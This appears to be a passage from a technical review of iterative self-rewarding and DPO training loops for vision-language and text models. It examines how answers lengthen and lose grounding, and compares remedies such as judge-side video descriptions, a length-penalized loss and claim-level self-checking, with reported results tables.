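A constant preference for the longer answer is enough to make answers longer each round. If the judge's bias also grew, so that each round's percentage increase was a tenth larger than the last, answers would lengthen by 92% over nine rounds. To find out whether the bias grows, one could give the round-one and round-nine judges the same pairs of short and padded answers, or keep the round-one model as judge throughout. Ahn and colleagues did neither, so their work is better evidence that length grows than that the bias does.

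### The lip gloss answer

*i-SRT* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example from plain self-rewarding. The model is asked why a video suggests lip gloss instead of lipstick, and text on the screen explains that lip gloss is easier to touch up. In round one, the model answers in 21 words that lip gloss is easier to apply and less messy. The answer grows to 91 words in round five and 107 in round nine. By then it calls lip gloss an "accessible beauty option" and says the video seems to promote it as a user-friendly product.

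The researchers present the first answer as concise and grounded, and the last as padded with irrelevant details and assumptions. But the last answer also quotes the on-screen text, which the first omits. The loop made this answer both more accurate and more padded, and a test that checks only for the correct reason would record an improvement.

Other examples show a clearer loss of grounding. The round-nine model describes a sprinter crossing the finish line when asked what an athlete is doing in a video of a long jump. In another video, the screen shows that a discus weighs 1.5 kg, but the self-rewarding model gives its weight as 5, 5.5 and 6 kg.

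### A description for the judge

*ISR-DPO* addresses this problem by giving the judge a detailed description of the video. The model writes this description before judging, using the video and its own description from the previous round. The judge then receives the video, the question, both answers and the new description, and picks the better answer. That answer becomes the chosen one and the other the rejected one, and DPO proceeds as before.

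This procedure does not address length directly. It may work because a judge that relies on text can at least use text about the video. For example, if the athlete lands in a sand pit in the description, the judge has reason to doubt an answer about a sprint. However, the same model writes the description and the answers, so both may contain the same invented detail. Revising an old description can also carry an error into later rounds.

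To check the verdicts, the team recruited 15 people for each of 100 questions. The judge agreed with people on 75% of pairs when it had the description and 59% when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%, so the plain self-rewarding model was training on labels only slightly better than chance. The team told the annotators to penalise digressions and unsupported details, so part of the improvement may reflect a weaker preference for length.

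With the description, both the chosen answers and the finished model's answers to the test questions were shorter than under self-rewarding. In the long-jump example, the answer still grew by about a fifth between rounds five and nine under both methods, from 54 words to 64 with the description and from 80 to 97 under self-rewarding.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent on seven sets of video questions. The last column is the loop without descriptions, which is plain self-rewarding:

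| Test set | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 9, no description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 75.6 | 81.6 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| VIDAL | 70.1 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 76.7 |
| WebVid | 80.7 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 87.2 |
| MSVD | 74.3 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 78.7 |
| MSR-VTT | 68.2 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 73.4 |
| TGIF | 73.6 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 77.1 |
| SSv2 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 54.7 | 54.3 |
| Average | 70.2 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 75.6 |

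The strongest earlier model in the comparison, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, also averages 70.2%, so the final model's lead comes from the loop. Most of that lead does not depend on the remedy, since self-rewarding alone produced 5.4 of the 6.8 points of accuracy gained over the nine rounds. Accuracy against a reference answer is evidently a poor measure of verbosity, because it rose in the same loop that padded the answers.

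Reusing the round-one description in every round averaged 76.2%, and writing a new one from scratch each time averaged 75.8%. Revising the previous description scored highest on all seven test sets, though the margins are small and the paper gives no error bars.

GPT-4 also compared the round-nine answers from the two loops, using the reference answer, and preferred ISR-DPO's on every test set. The prompt asked it to judge relevance as well as accuracy, so this comparison could reflect padding that the accuracy scores miss.

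### A length penalty in the loss

A more direct remedy comes from text models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds and added a length term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,p_m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Here $p_m$ is the usual DPO margin of the chosen answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$, with the model from the start of the round as the reference. $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.02.

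If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer, the length term adds 1 point to its lead before any training. The pair's weight in training then falls from 0.50 to 0.27, because the loss counts part of the preference as already learned. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, so pairs with shorter chosen answers affect training more.

The team applied the penalty from the second round on. The next table shows the average length of answers in characters and the win rate against GPT-4 Preview, with GPT-4 as the judge:

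| Model | Length | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, no penalty yet | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2 | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3 | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3, penalty never applied | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

Without the penalty, answers grew by roughly 65% per round after the first. The longer answers won more often in the raw comparison but less often after adjustment for length. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, they won 18.1% of comparisons, while answers trained with the penalty won 20.7%. A single round of DPO did better than either, at 22.1%.

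Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 72.0% before training to 65.8% after the third round with the penalty. Liu and colleagues do not report this score for the loop without the penalty, so the penalty may not be the cause. They also acknowledge that length and verbosity are different. In the lip gloss example, a per-token penalty would discourage the sentence that quotes the on-screen reason as much as the padding around it.

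A fixed outside reward model labelled the pairs in these experiments, so repeatedly retraining the answering model is enough to inflate the length of its answers, even when the reward model never changes.

Later work has found that the training method can affect length independently of the judge, so even a perfectly unbiased judge would not guarantee stable length. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that DPO's loss was larger when the chosen answer was the longer one, so training gives those pairs more weight. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compared two related reinforcement learning algorithms, changing only the loss, and found that GRPO made answers longer while GSPO made them shorter.

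The labels still affect answer length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a text model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels that always preferred the larger model's answer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that removing the bias from the labels before DPO gave a better win rate and better length control than a length-controlled form of DPO. This favours correcting the judge over penalising long answers, at least for text.

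### Loops that check individual claims

In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from a weakness that a model can help correct by judging its own output. LLaVA-1.5-7B may invent a clock while describing a picture, yet answer "no" when asked whether there is one. When the team deleted the invented objects that the model denied seeing when asked, the share of captions with invented objects fell from 49% to 36%.

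Their method, OSCAR, has the model write a description sentence by sentence and check each sentence for absent objects. A complete description also gets a score for consistency, fluency and lack of redundancy, but only if every object in it appears in the dataset's list of objects for that image. DPO then trains the model on the best and worst descriptions and sentences. These are the results on the AMBER hallucination test, in per cent:

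| Model | Answers with hallucinations | Objects in the image that the answers mention |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 49.6 |
| OSCAR, round 1 | 22.1 | 46.0 |
| OSCAR, round 2 | 19.4 | 45.4 |
| OSCAR, round 3 | 17.2 | 45.7 |

Hallucination fell in every round, so a loop that includes self-checking doesn't have to lose its grounding. But the object lists also helped, and they are outside information. After one round without them, 45.6% of captions on another test had invented objects, compared with 32.0% for the full method. The finished model also mentions slightly fewer real objects. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, so some of the improvement could come from shorter answers.

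Answers can get longer without becoming less grounded per word. In *EVA-Cap* (2026), reinforcement learning increased the average video caption from 633 to 748 tokens, while hallucinations stayed at about 8 per 1,000 tokens. The average caption therefore contained about 17% more false details, but it also covered more of the events in the video. Someone who wants a complete description might accept the additional errors, but when a question needs only a one-sentence answer, the extra material is mostly a drawback.

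*video-SALMONN 2* (2025) counts both missing and invented events when choosing preference pairs. A language model finds them by comparing each caption with a list of events from a reference caption. The caption with the lower total is preferred, and the team drops pairs with close totals. Harmless repetition does not add to the total.

Labels can get worse over time when they come only from the model's own outputs. *VisPlay* (2025) has one copy of a vision-language model write questions about images and another answer them, and takes the most common answer as the label. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the estimated accuracy of these labels fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. The questions also became harder, which would lower accuracy even if bias did not grow. In a related loop for text models, the questions kept getting longer, and *Guided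 Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) kept their length stable by adding a small amount of human data.

### When only the judge is retrained

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, retrain a judge over four rounds but leave the model that writes the answers unchanged. For open questions, that model inserts errors into an answer, and the original counts as better. For questions with short answers, its most frequent answer counts as better. The judge evaluates each pair in both orders, and its next round of training uses only reasoning that led to the expected verdict both times.

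The judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench went from 38.3% to 45.2%, 52.1%, 48.8% and finally 53.8%. On the hallucination pairs, it reached 52.9% in round two and dropped to 42.6% in round three before recovering. With several hundred pairs, a 10-point drop is too large to be chance, so even this more controlled loop doesn't improve steadily.

Answer length cannot compound here or in DT2IT-MRM, because a judge with a growing length bias could at worst pick the longer answer in every pair. An answering model in training can keep writing more until it reaches its output limit.

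Neither kind of loop removes errors that the judge shares with its labels. If the base model usually miscounts the mugs in a photograph, Lin and colleagues' method treats the wrong count as the better answer. Experiments on text by Liu and colleagues show that a length bias left in a reward model becomes more harmful when developers use that model to train an answering model over several rounds.

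The description from *ISR-DPO* should be easy to transfer, because it changes only the judge's input. An annotator could write a description before labelling a fixed set of pairs, although nobody appears to have trained a reward model on labels made this way. The length penalty transfers less well. Adding the same term to the Bradley-Terry loss would lower the learned reward by $\alpha$ per token. This is equivalent to the fixed length penalty already tried with text reward models, and it carries the same risk of penalizing useful detail.
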